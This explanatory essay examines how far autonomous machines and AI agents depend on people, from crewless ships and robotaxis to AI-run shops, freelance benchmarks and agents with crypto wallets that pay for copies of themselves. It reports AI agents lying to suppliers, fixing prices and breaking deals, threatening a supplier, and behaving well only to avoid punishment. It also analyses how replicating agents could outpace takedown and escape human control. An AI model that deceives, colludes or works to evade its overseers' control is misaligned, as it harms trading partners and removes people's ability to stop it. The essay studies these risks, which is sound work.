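Defiant's voyages so far have been much shorter than a year. It entered the Pacific from Washington State on 4 September 2025 and sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles to Port Hueneme in five days, averaging about 9 knots. In a week of tests there, it reached almost 20 knots and docked by itself several times. It then sailed another 1,000 nautical miles before arriving in Long Beach at the end of the month. That trip can't have lasted much more than two weeks, or about 4% of a year.

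In 2022 DARPA planned to finish with a three-month demonstration at sea, which Naval News expected around the turn of 2025. In April 2025 TWZ's *Defiant Drone Ship Gets Closer To Months-Long DARPA At Sea Demonstration* still described a cruise of several months as the next step before DARPA handed the ship to the Navy. DARPA's log up to March 2026 lists no such cruise. Arc's November press release gives Defiant's endurance as up to 90 days, about a quarter of the year that DARPA advertises. It presents the 90 days as something the design allows and mentions no voyage of that length.

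The trips are good evidence that the ship can navigate and dock without a crew. They are much weaker evidence about its spare capacity, because a new ship should get through two weeks with most of its machines intact. That capacity will be properly tested when several machines have broken and the ship has to keep going on the others.

A smaller vessel suggests how this might work. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* describes an eight-day trip off California by the T38, a 38-foot boat with two engines and no crew. To save fuel, the boat spent two of those days, about 400 nautical miles from shore, holding its position on one engine at a time and alternating between the two. This is the maker's account of a short trip, and both engines were healthy, but one was evidently enough for the boat to do its job.

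### When independence is worth paying for

Waymo and DARPA differ mainly because it is much easier to get a person to a taxi than to a ship at sea. In a city, there is nearly always someone within a few minutes of a stuck car who will close its door for $11.25. If a ship 500 nautical miles out needs an equally simple fix, a boat travelling at 15 knots takes 33 hours to reach it and 33 hours to return. Two mechanics at an assumed $50 an hour would cost over $6,600 in wages, not including the boat, and the ship might be useless while it waits. The alternative is to keep mechanics on board, but then the ship would need the beds and kitchen that a crewless design leaves out.

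This suggests a rule: owners pay for machines that look after themselves where human access is expensive, and keep people where it is cheap. (The journalist Timothy Lee makes a wider argument from repair costs, covered in "How many people AI systems need to keep existing".) An owner deciding whether to remove a particular job would compare two yearly costs:

number of visits × (travel + work + time the machine stands idle)

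and

the cost of a design that doesn't need the visits.

Automated charging depots look like an exception. Reaching a car costs almost nothing in a depot, where workers are already standing next to it, yet companies want to automate the plugging in. When Tesla presented its Cybercab robotaxi in October 2024, it said the car would charge wirelessly and showed a robotic arm cleaning the cabin.

The number of visits explains this. If a worker paid $30 an hour takes two minutes to plug in a car and later unplug it, each visit costs $1. A charger that serves 20 cars a day would then need $7,300 of labor a year, so an automatic connector that costs less than that per year to buy and maintain would pay for itself. The connector also works in easier conditions than anything on Defiant. It stays in one place under a roof, and if it jams, someone can walk over and fix it. Because workers can reach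 it cheaply, it doesn't have to be very reliable, which makes automation cheaper too.

Waymo's doors also seem to break the rule. Paying someone to close one is cheap, and the companies call it a "rare event", but Euronews (2026) reports that future Waymo cars should have automated doors. At 400,000 rides a week, each of the 3,000 cars averages about 7,000 a year. If we assume that one ride in a thousand ends with an open door, the company would pay gig workers about $80 per car per year. That is too little to justify rebuilding an existing car's doors, but it might justify adding motors to a new model, whose doors have to be built anyway. The case for motors is stronger because a stuck car earns nothing and blocks the street until somebody arrives.

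The rule can also fail in the other direction. Astronauts serviced the Hubble Space Telescope five times between 1993 and 2009, although few places are more expensive to reach. NASA sent them because it would have been even harder to build a telescope that could correct its own faulty optics and install new cameras.

So the cost of getting people to the machine is a useful first guess at which jobs will be designed away, but how often they must visit and how hard it is to do without them can matter more. In a city fleet, routine depot jobs such as charging will likely be automated first, while people will probably keep the rare and varied jobs on the street for longer. The owner of a ship in mid-ocean has reason to eliminate every job at once, because even one that still needs a person requires either a long voyage to reach the ship or a crew on board.

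### The owner's independence

In both cases the owner becomes less dependent on particular people. Waymo no longer needs a driver for each car, and it has spread its remote agents over four centres. If one centre goes down, the system automatically moves its work to the others. In Emerson's terms, Waymo has found other sources of the same help, so each group of workers has less power over it. The cars themselves are no more independent, because they still run on Waymo's electricity and go where Waymo sends them.

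The Navy would likewise need fewer sailors at sea, but it would still need people in shipyards to do a year's worth of Defiant's repairs in one visit. DARPA wanted modular parts that a yacht yard could replace, so that the ship wouldn't have to wait for one of the few yards equipped for warships.

Spare capacity slows an owner who wants to stop a machine by withholding supplies or repairs. If Waymo leaves a car uncharged tonight, the car won't run tomorrow. If Defiant works as planned, refusing to repair it might have no effect for a year. The Navy would have to stop it by radio or wait until it needed fuel.

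## AI systems running a shop: can they earn more than they cost?

Waymo's cars bring in fares, but the company collects the money and decides which bills to pay. An AI agent that runs a business handles money more directly, because it sets prices, orders stock and monitors the bank balance. If it earned more than it cost, its sponsor could stop paying for it. Researchers have begun to treat earning money as a measurable skill, like mathematics or programming.

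Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, has run many of these trials. Its founders, Backlund and Petersson (2025), note in *Vending-Bench* that an AI system would have to acquire capital in many of the scenarios in which it becomes dangerous, and that the ability to do so also makes it useful to a business.

### A simulated vending machine

In Vending-Bench, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders from them by email and sets its own prices. A second AI agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies and estimates how strongly customers react to prices, and a formula turns those estimates into daily sales. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model fails to pay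 the fee for ten days in a row.

Backlund and Petersson scored each run by net worth, counting cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the early 2025 models they tried, averaged $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person who played for five hours reached $844. But Sonnet sold nothing in its worst run, and only one of the two models' ten runs ended with more cash than the original $500. Much of the models' net worth was in unsold drinks, which couldn't cover server costs until they were sold.

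Most failures began when the model tried to restock on the morning a delivery was due, before the goods had arrived, and treated the resulting error as a disaster. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, reported the charge to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, gave a supplier one second to refund it. Both could have recovered by checking the stock again later. Memory limits don't seem to explain the breakdowns, because Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation across models (0.17) between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped.

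Backlund and Petersson also changed the daily fee for a weaker model, GPT-4o mini. A $5 fee ended every run within 100 days, but removing the fee didn't increase sales, and the model often waited for the next day. They suggest that it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost, but the five runs per setting were too few and too uneven to show whether that is right.

### Project Vend

In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in the company's San Francisco office, with help from Andon Labs. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment, and its customers were Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers.

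Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop's shelves, and the agent's instructions set an hourly fee for this work. Because the agent's email tool couldn't reach anyone outside the experiment, the employees also acted as its wholesaler, without telling it. Anthropic supplied the model, and the published part of the instructions lists no charge for it.

Those instructions leave the starting balance blank. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports a starting balance of $1,000 for a real vending trial that ended in ruin after the agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Anthropic mentions none of these purchases, so the $1,000 may come from another trial, such as the one Anthropic later set up in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom.

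Claudius ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The causes were mostly ordinary mistakes in trading:

- It quoted prices without checking its costs. Its worst fall in value came after it bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which were a running joke among the staff, and sold them for less than it had paid.
- It gave discounts to almost anyone who argued for one, and gave some goods away. It promised to end a 25% staff discount after someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, then went back to offering discounts within days.
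- It passed up easy profits, including an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sell online for $15.
- For a while it told customers to send their payments to an account that didn't exist.

Claudius also had a dispute with its supplier, Andon Labs. It invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and when a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". In Emerson's terms, Claudius was threatening to reduce its dependence by finding another supplier. But it had no other supplier to turn to, because every email it could send went to Andon Labs.

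Anthropic blamed many of the errors on poor tools and on Claude's training to be helpful. *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how the company then ran Claudius on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Claudius also had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most useful changes. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared.

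A second agent, Seymour Cash, was added as chief executive to enforce discipline, but Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of it. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. In one message that Anthropic quotes, Cash told Claudius how much more it had to sell to reach a $15,000 target, and the figure was wrong by $63.55.

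The improvement also depended on people. Claudius still couldn't make purchases by itself, so a person checked each one. Tungsten cubes became easier to sell at a profit once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver for them. Staff stopped the two agents from signing an illegal contract for onion futures and from hiring a guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Customers had also tired of haggling. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

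### Shops with a lease and employees

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and others close to the industry. They had made more than $14,000 in sales, which Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) distinguishes from profits. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

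Luna chose the products and prices, advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves. Luna mishandled the staff schedule and placed large orders that the shop didn't need, including too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, adds that Luna made false statements about the store, monitored its employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

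Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. After 13 days, the agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that revenue was growing but that novelty would not "sustain a three-year lease". Even if Andon Labs pays the rent separately, the $100,000 would not cover one full-time attendant for three years. It comes to about $2,800 a month, while an attendant at an assumed $20 an hour costs almost $3,500.

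By June 2026 Andon Labs was running cafés as well. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the businesses have no human "decision-makers", although they employ people for physical work. At one, the lead agent found a barista by posting the job, screening résumés and interviewing applicants by phone. Distill Intelligence reports that another agent, Mona, made sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor, roughly $5,000, and lost money on at least one event. Mona's total, like Luna's, counts only sales, so it doesn't show that a shop covers its costs.

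### Higher scores and broken promises

Vending-Bench 2, which Andon Labs released in late 2025, is closer to these real shops. The AI again starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but the test lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the score is the money in the bank at the end, averaged over five runs, and no longer includes unsold drinks. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

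In results reported in late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182, about 18% of the human estimate. It competed against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each running its own machine on the same busy street, so its score may not be comparable with those of models that played alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the three could email one another under false names and soon discussed prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Opus 5 signed price-fixing agreements while secretly undercutting its rivals, and broke 11 agreements in all, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026).

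Other models have behaved similarly. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published by Andon Labs in June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competitor and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Fable 5 also planned to turn a rival into its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain".

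Cheating doesn't always raise profits. Fable 5 earned less than expected despite its cartels, while Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier models and also earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model seemed to turn down collusion because of the risk that the simulation might punish it, which is not a reassuring reason for good behaviour. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may also cheat more freely than it would in a real shop, so these results are a better guide to which tactics models can find than to how often they would use them. A real owner who told an agent to maximise profit would receive the gains from a cartel but would probably also have to pay the fine.

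Several other groups published tests of this kind in 2026. *AutoVend* (2026), which itself covers vending machines at several sites, lists tests that use simulated online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. It also cautions that researchers can learn little from a final balance about why an agent did well or badly.

### From trading profit to full cost

A shop's trading profit is its sales minus the cost of goods and any other costs in its accounts. An AI-run shop's accounts may leave out the cost of the model and of much of the human work. To see how much this matters, suppose that Opus 5's record balance came from a real machine.

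The model's bill is uncertain, so the table below uses a high estimate. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports up to 6,000 messages and 100 million tokens of output per run, with a memory of 69,000 tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) If the model reread its whole memory before each message, it would read 414 million tokens. LLM Stats' *Vending-Bench 2* lists prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written for the leading Anthropic model. The table also assumes a starting balance of $500, two hours of restocking a week at $25 an hour, and two hours of approving purchases and fixing mistakes a week, done by a person at $60 an hour.

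| One year of a vending machine | Amount | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance | $11,182 | $11,182 |
| Starting money | −$500 | $10,682 (trading profit) |
| Text the model reads | −$2,070 | $8,612 |
| Text the model writes | −$2,500 | $6,112 |
| Restocking, 104 hours | −$2,600 | $3,512 |
| Supervision, 104 hours | −$6,240 | −$2,728 |

A trading profit of nearly $10,700 becomes a loss of about $2,700. Supervision is the main reason, even with this high estimate of the model's cost. The shop breaks even only if the supervisor spends at most a little over an hour a week on it. If the model cost nothing, that limit would rise to about two and a half hours. The *Vending-Bench 2* summary also mentions a charge of $100 per million tokens of output inside the simulation. That would come to as much as $10,000 a run, which is hard to reconcile with the scores, so the table leaves it out. If the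 simulation did deduct such a charge, the shop did better than the table suggests.

Like Waymo, the owner can improve the result by giving each supervisor more machines. Better trading would help even more. A model that reached $63,000, Andon Labs' estimate for a human, could pay for nearly 18 hours of supervision a week and still break even. But in a real office, customers would try to talk it into unprofitable deals.

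### Freelance work without shelves

An AI agent that sells digital work doesn't need people to restock its goods. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI tested whether agents could earn money this way, using real freelance projects. The researchers started from the 64 job categories on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that involved physical labour, took a long time to evaluate or didn't work with their review software, and they excluded work that required talking with a client. They then bought samples of past work from 358 experienced freelancers. After several rounds of checks, and with some projects from other sources, they had 240 projects, including animation, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours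 and cost $200.

Each AI agent received the client's original brief and files. Three human reviewers then compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best agent of 2025, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. This share is lower than its success rate because the jobs it completed paid less than average. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

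That result is now out of date. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These tests used newer models and better software tools around them. The Decoder first reported 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects.

The pass rate directly affects profit because an agent also pays for its failed attempts. At 2.5%, it makes 40 attempts on average for each job that a client accepts. If clients pay $200 on acceptance, the agent loses money when an attempt, including the model's bill, costs more than $5. At 15.8%, the limit is about $32.

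The actual earnings would probably be lower. Mazeika and colleagues valued each job at the human freelancer's price, but a client who can run the same model for $20 has little reason to pay an agent $200. A freelancer whose work fails five times out of six would also soon run out of clients unless somebody checked the work first, and Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even a high score wouldn't show that AI could replace a whole profession, because the projects are too self-contained.

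### Profit and independence

A profitable year in a simulation is good evidence that a model can stick to a plan over thousands of steps, bargain with suppliers and keep enough cash to reorder. The 2025 models often failed at this, so models have improved. A simulated profit is weaker evidence that a model could earn enough to cover its own operating costs. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that the field lacks comprehensive tests that measure revenue and operating costs together. They would need such tests to tell whether an agent meets the break-even condition (see "AI agents with their own wallets").

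Even a shop that covered all its costs would not make its agent independent. In every trial, someone else provided the starting money, and Andon Labs or Anthropic could take back the profits or switch off the model. Claudius couldn't spend any money without asking a person. Profit mainly gives the owner a reason to keep the agent running. In Emerson's terms, the owner comes to want more of what the agent provides, but the agent still has nowhere else to get what it needs.

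Luna's shop shows how an AI system's need for human labour could come to give people less control over it. Claudius relied on Andon Labs to fill the fridge and could do nothing about it except complain. Luna can advertise for an attendant and hire another if the first leaves. An agent with money doesn't need any particular person to stock its shelves, as long as somebody will take the job. Andon Labs can still stop Luna, because the bank account and the lease belong to people.

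## AI agents with their own wallets

Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' boutique, couldn't open a bank account by itself because banks accept only people and organisations as customers. Cryptocurrency removes that obstacle. Since 2024, several developers have given AI agents digital wallets so that the agents can collect money and pay their own bills, although collecting money has proved much harder than paying bills.

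### Keys, stablecoins and x402

A wallet is software that holds the cryptographic keys that control digital money. The keys come in pairs, and each key is a very long number. The public key gives the wallet an address that anyone can send money to, much like an account number. The private key is used to sign payments out of the wallet. Computers on the network verify each signature and add the payment to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, without checking who or what signed it. Whoever has the private key can spend the money, including a program, which can store the key as easily as a person can.

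Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, proposes blockchains as the basis for trade between AI agents, partly because an agent can generate a pair of cryptographic keys as soon as it starts, while a bank would ask for a passport. The other reason is that the payments can be very small. Card companies typically charge about 30 cents plus a percentage, so selling a single database lookup for a tenth of a cent by card would lose money. Some newer blockchain networks charge only a fraction of a cent per payment.

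Agents mostly pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady price. The American company Circle issues one called USDC and redeems each token for a dollar. An agent with 30 USDC can pay for a $1-a-day server for 30 days. If it held bitcoin instead, the number of days would change hourly with bitcoin's price.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced a protocol called x402 in 2025 to let software pay for things on the web. The name comes from "402 Payment Required", a reply code that the web's designers set aside in the 1990s and hardly anyone used. build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026) describes how agents use it on build or die, a platform where each agent pays for its computing from a deposit:

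1. The agent sends a web request, for example for the current price of a cryptocurrency.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price, the address to pay and the blockchain to use.
3. The agent pays in USDC.
4. It sends the request again, and the server returns the data.

In step 3, the agent pays by signing a permission to transfer a certain amount of USDC, according to a project description published by Chainlink. Someone else can then submit the signed permission to the blockchain. The agent needs no account, password or card, and no person has to approve the payment unless the wallet requires it.

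An agent with its own wallet still depends on people. The private key has to be stored on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can usually copy the key. Xu concedes that today's agents depend on a person who holds the legal identity, the bank account or the keys. A partial remedy is to keep the key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, although the owner can still switch off the machine.

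### From Bitcoin proposals to Truth Terminal

The idea of a program that earns the money it needs to run is nearly as old as Bitcoin. In the early 2010s the Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell sketched StorJ, a program that would store people's files for bitcoin and use the proceeds to rent its own servers. If it saved enough, it would rent another server to run a copy of itself. In 2013 another Bitcoin developer, Mike Hearn, described driverless taxis that would own themselves, spend their fares on fuel and repairs, and use any surplus to buy more taxis. Nobody built either system as proposed. A fixed program like StorJ would also have struggled if its customers left, because it had no way to find something else to sell, whereas a program that uses a language model could.

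The first AI system to become famous for its wealth was Truth Terminal, a language model that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey set up in 2024 to post on X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year, someone created a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the model's posts, and people sent some of it to the model's wallet. Truth Terminal promoted the coin, its price soared, and news outlets called the model a crypto millionaire.

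Ayrey controlled the wallet, so Truth Terminal could post about its money but couldn't spend it without him. No country recognises software as an owner, so the money legally belonged to Ayrey or to any organisation he chose to hold it. Truth Terminal also didn't earn its fortune by selling a service. Qu and colleagues point out that most agents with wallets have relied on a single source of income, typically issuing joke coins, which leaves them vulnerable if a platform changes its rules.

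### Automaton

On 17 February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human", as CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports. The software's documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*, describes how it should work:

1. A person installs the software and gives the agent a name, a starting instruction and the creator's own wallet address.
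2. The software generates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and uses it to sign in to Conway's services.
3. The agent repeats a cycle. Its language model reads the balance and the history so far, chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and observes the result.
4. When money runs low, the agent switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks. At a balance of zero, it stops.
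5. An agent with money to spare can rent another virtual machine, put money into a new wallet and write a starting instruction for a copy. The copy then has to pay its own bills.

The agents pay Conway Cloud, Wen's own service, in stablecoins for rented machines and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Wen therefore has customers even if none of the agents makes a profit.

Conway Research claims that Automaton needs no human operator, but the software includes a command that lets the creator add money to the agent's wallet. An agent that has earned nothing can keep running as long as its creator is willing to pay. The creator also has the right to inspect every change the agent makes to its own code.

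These are the maker's claims about a design, and the little evidence of what such agents earn is much less impressive. vmxd's *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real* reviews a project that it doesn't name but whose pitch closely matches Automaton's. One user reported running it for 14 days, during which it completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on its language model and earned nothing.

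The agent went wrong by giving itself tasks it could complete without a single customer, such as "Create live proposal batch #265" and compiling lists of possible clients. It spent about 14 cents per goal on this busywork. vmxd thought the engineering was good but had gone into spending money, which is easier than earning it. This is a second-hand account of one run, so it can't prove that every Automaton fails, but it matches what happened on build or die, where more figures are public.

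AI agents do seem able to spend money from their own wallets. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes in the voice of an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for over 230 hours and paid for its own computing in USDC.

### What the agents on build or die earned

On the platform build or die, a user chose a goal and a language model for an agent and paid a deposit. The agent received a virtual machine, a wallet, a web browser and an email address. Every use of the model reduced the deposit. When the deposit reached zero, the user had 24 hours to add money before the platform shut the agent down permanently.

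In April 2026, build or die published figures for the eight public agents that had spent the most, all of which had been running for 37 days. The list doesn't give their revenue, but the deposits allow an estimate. Seven of the eight deposits were a few cents above $15, and for three agents the extra cents match the number of calls to their one-cent services almost exactly. Bridge-tracker, for instance, had received 32 calls and had an extra 31 cents. The table assumes that the extra cents are revenue.

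| Agent | Spent | Probable revenue | Share of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridge-tracker | $6.96 | $0.31 | 4.5% |
| contract-reader | $5.88 | $0.20 | 3.4% |
| price-feed | $5.95 | $0.19 | 3.2% |
| news-digest | $6.07 | $0.13 | 2.1% |
| token-info | $6.50 | $0.09 | 1.4% |
| text-tools | $5.82 | $0.05 | 0.9% |
| wallet-scanner | $6.90 | $0.05 | 0.7% |
| url-monitor | $7.65 | $0.00 | 0% |
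| All eight | $51.73 | $1.02 | 2.0% |

Sales grew a little afterwards. build or die's *Live Bots* shows 14 agents running and 324 calls to their services in total, worth $3.24 if every caller paid a cent. The cheapest hosting plan cost $3 a month, so that would have paid for about one month of hosting for one agent, not counting its language model.

This is partly because most of the agents sold cryptocurrency prices, token details or news collected from public websites, where customers could get much of it free. Many of the buyers were other agents on the platform. One agent, News-digest, reported earning 55 cents from other bots and had not yet received an outside payment. When agents buy from one another, they only move their users' deposits around, and the total shrinks as they pay for language models.

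Most of the agents closed. Thirteen of the first 23 had closed when the founder introduced the platform on Product Hunt, a website for new products. By mid-May 2026, build or die's *The Graveyard* (2026) listed 66 closed agents. Of the first 20 on the list, six had run out of money, users had shut down five, and the list gave no cause for nine. One agent, base-bridge, had started up 950 times without receiving any calls.

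The platform later stopped too. *Autonomous AI Agents with Real Budgets*, from build or die, says the first season is offline and asks visitors whether they want another. The platform's showcase agent, theking, had sold other bots 49 calls in 26 days, at one cent each.

These figures come from the platform itself and cover only a few dozen small experiments, many run on cheap models. A seller outside the platform had a similar experience. Cruz's *1,713 Agent Probes, Zero Organic Payments, 107 Autonomous OODA Cycles* describes a data marketplace that also used x402 and let five AI models make its business decisions. Its server requested payment 1,713 times and received 11 cents, all from the founders' own tests.

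### Four levels and a break-even condition

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that obtains and spends the resources for its own operation without continuing human participation. They divide the path to it into four levels, which differ in what it takes to stop the agent:

1. A tool-assisted agent can carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can stop it by ending the program or cancelling its passwords.
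2. An economically self-sustained agent controls money and earns enough to cover its costs. The company that hosts it can still shut it down, however much money it has.
3. A replication-persistent agent can rent new machines and move its keys and memory to them, so shutting down one machine doesn't end it.
4. A fully self-sovereign agent can also change its methods, tools and code when its old ones stop working. It no longer needs its developer.

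Automaton is designed to reach the fourth level. The agent in the 14-day run had a wallet but no income, so it was still at the first level.

An agent reaches the second level by meeting the break-even condition, the point at which its expected revenue covers its running costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

All the terms cover the same period, such as a week:

- E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect on average.
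- C_inf is the cost of running the language model.
- C_tool is the cost of other software services.
- C_cloud is the rent for computers and storage.
- C_tx is the fees for cryptocurrency payments.
- C_retry is the money wasted on failed attempts. This can be a large cost for a freelance agent whose clients reject most of its work.

Qu and colleagues cite a claim by MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, that one of its models can run for about $1 an hour. They also cite a LinkedIn post in which a developer called Benavides reported that an agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. At $1 an hour, running a model continuously for 30 days would cost $720. The figures for cost and earnings come from different systems, so combining them is only illustrative.

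| Over 30 days | $200 once, then nothing | $200 every week | $100 every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200 | $857 | $429 |
| Cost of the model | $720 | $720 | $720 |
| Remaining | −$520 | $137 | −$291 |

If every week were as good as the reported one, the agent would have $137 left to cover the other four costs, or less than $5 a day. If its revenue fell by half, it would lose $291. That could easily happen, because the website that pays for the posts might change its rules, or other people might run similar agents that compete for the same readers.

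The agent could respond by working less. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only at a few tasks or during certain periods. At $100 a week, it could cover the cost of running its model for about 14 hours a day. They also expect models to become cheaper, although the price that clients will pay for a blog post may fall just as quickly.

An agent that stops running when its balance reaches zero can't survive indefinitely by breaking even on average. It needs either a profit or someone to give it more money. Suppose it has $100 in reserve and each week either gains or loses $50, with equal chances. One time in four, it loses money in both of the first two weeks and stops. If it avoids that, it will still reach zero eventually, because some run of bad weeks will be long enough to use up its savings.

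### Making copies faster than others remove them

At the third level, what has to survive is a whole family of copies. Qu and colleagues state the condition for this as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which hosts, platforms or authorities remove them.

Copies cost money, so this condition is harder to meet than the break-even condition. An agent that exactly covers its costs has nothing left to pay for a copy. If a new copy costs K to set up, each existing copy needs a daily surplus greater than

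K × λ_takedown

to make copies faster than others remove them. Suppose K is $40 and a copy lasts 20 days on average before someone removes it, so λ_takedown is 0.05 a day. Each copy then has to save more than $2 a day, or $60 over 30 days. The blog-writing agent could manage this in its good month if its other costs stayed below $77.

Even a family that meets the condition may die out early by bad luck. In the simplest model, where copies appear and disappear at random and independently, a family that starts with one copy dies out with probability λ_takedown ÷ λ_spawn. If new copies appear 25% faster than old ones disappear, the chance is 80%. Starting with ten copies reduces it to about 11%.

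But removals are often not independent. If all the copies rent machines from the same company, it can close every account on the same afternoon. Like Defiant's spare generators on a single faulty electrical network, the copies can then all fail together. Qu and colleagues suggest that governments and companies could also slow the copying by watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental, or by requiring customers to prove they are human.

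Who gains from the copies depends on who controls their wallets. Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements: each copy can keep its own money, all the copies can share a wallet with the developer, or each copy can keep what it needs and pay the developer part of any surplus, like a tax. They expect developers to choose one of the last two at first, because those earn them money. A shared wallet also lets the developer stop the copies by emptying it, so the developer's desire for profit may preserve some human control.

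### Would earning agents take over?

Omohundro's argument for independence requires a system with a goal that it needs to keep running to achieve. The selection argument doesn't require the system to want anything:

1. People start many agents with different instructions and ways of making money.
2. Agents that can't pay their bills stop.
3. Agents that earn a surplus keep running, and some pay for copies that inherit whatever worked.
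4. Over time, most of the agents still running are good at making money and staying in operation, even if nobody intended this.

Developers already use this reasoning to promote their products. *Autonomous AI Agents*, from build or die, advertises "economic selection pressure" and promises that agents earning revenue will live. Conway Research writes that selection pressure will determine which families of agents survive.

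So far, earnings have had little to do with which agents survive, and low running costs may have mattered more. The eight agents on build or die spent about 17 cents a day each, so a $15 deposit would have lasted nearly three months without any sales. After 37 days, url-monitor, which had no apparent revenue, was still running, and so was bridge-tracker, which had probably earned the most. Another agent spent $11 a day on a more expensive model and closed within a week.

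Whether an agent kept running also depended on people's decisions. The user of an agent called paid-api-2 shut it down after its first call. nous-origin's *Network Post-Mortem*, written in the voice of an agent, describes a network of 38 registered agents that lost 1.365 ether, worth a few thousand dollars, in an apparent theft that no bank could reverse. Most of the operators then stopped running their agents. The author wrote that it was still running because its operator kept paying, and that it didn't know why the operator did so.

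The third step is also missing. Conway Research explains how an Automaton would pay for a copy of itself but gives no example of one doing so out of its earnings. Without profitable agents that copy themselves, a successful method can spread only if people decide to copy it.

Sponsors' choices about which agents to fund could still have effects that nobody planned. People will keep paying for agents they find useful, cheap or entertaining, as Truth Terminal's admirers did, and will be less willing to switch them off.

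If some agents did become profitable, the selection argument would apply more strongly. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent seeking revenue may earn more from spam, phishing or other crimes than from honest work. They think training a model to respect the law would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

Automaton has three built-in rules that forbid harming people, allow only honest work and require the agent to accept shutdown rather than break the first rule. The agent can rewrite most of its own code but not these rules. But anyone who downloads the software can change them, because Conway Research released it under a licence that allows changes. If dishonest versions earned more, they could afford more copies. They would also attract more complaints and removals, so crime would raise both sides of the persistence condition, and it isn't obvious which would rise faster.

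### Buterin's objection and the suppliers that remain

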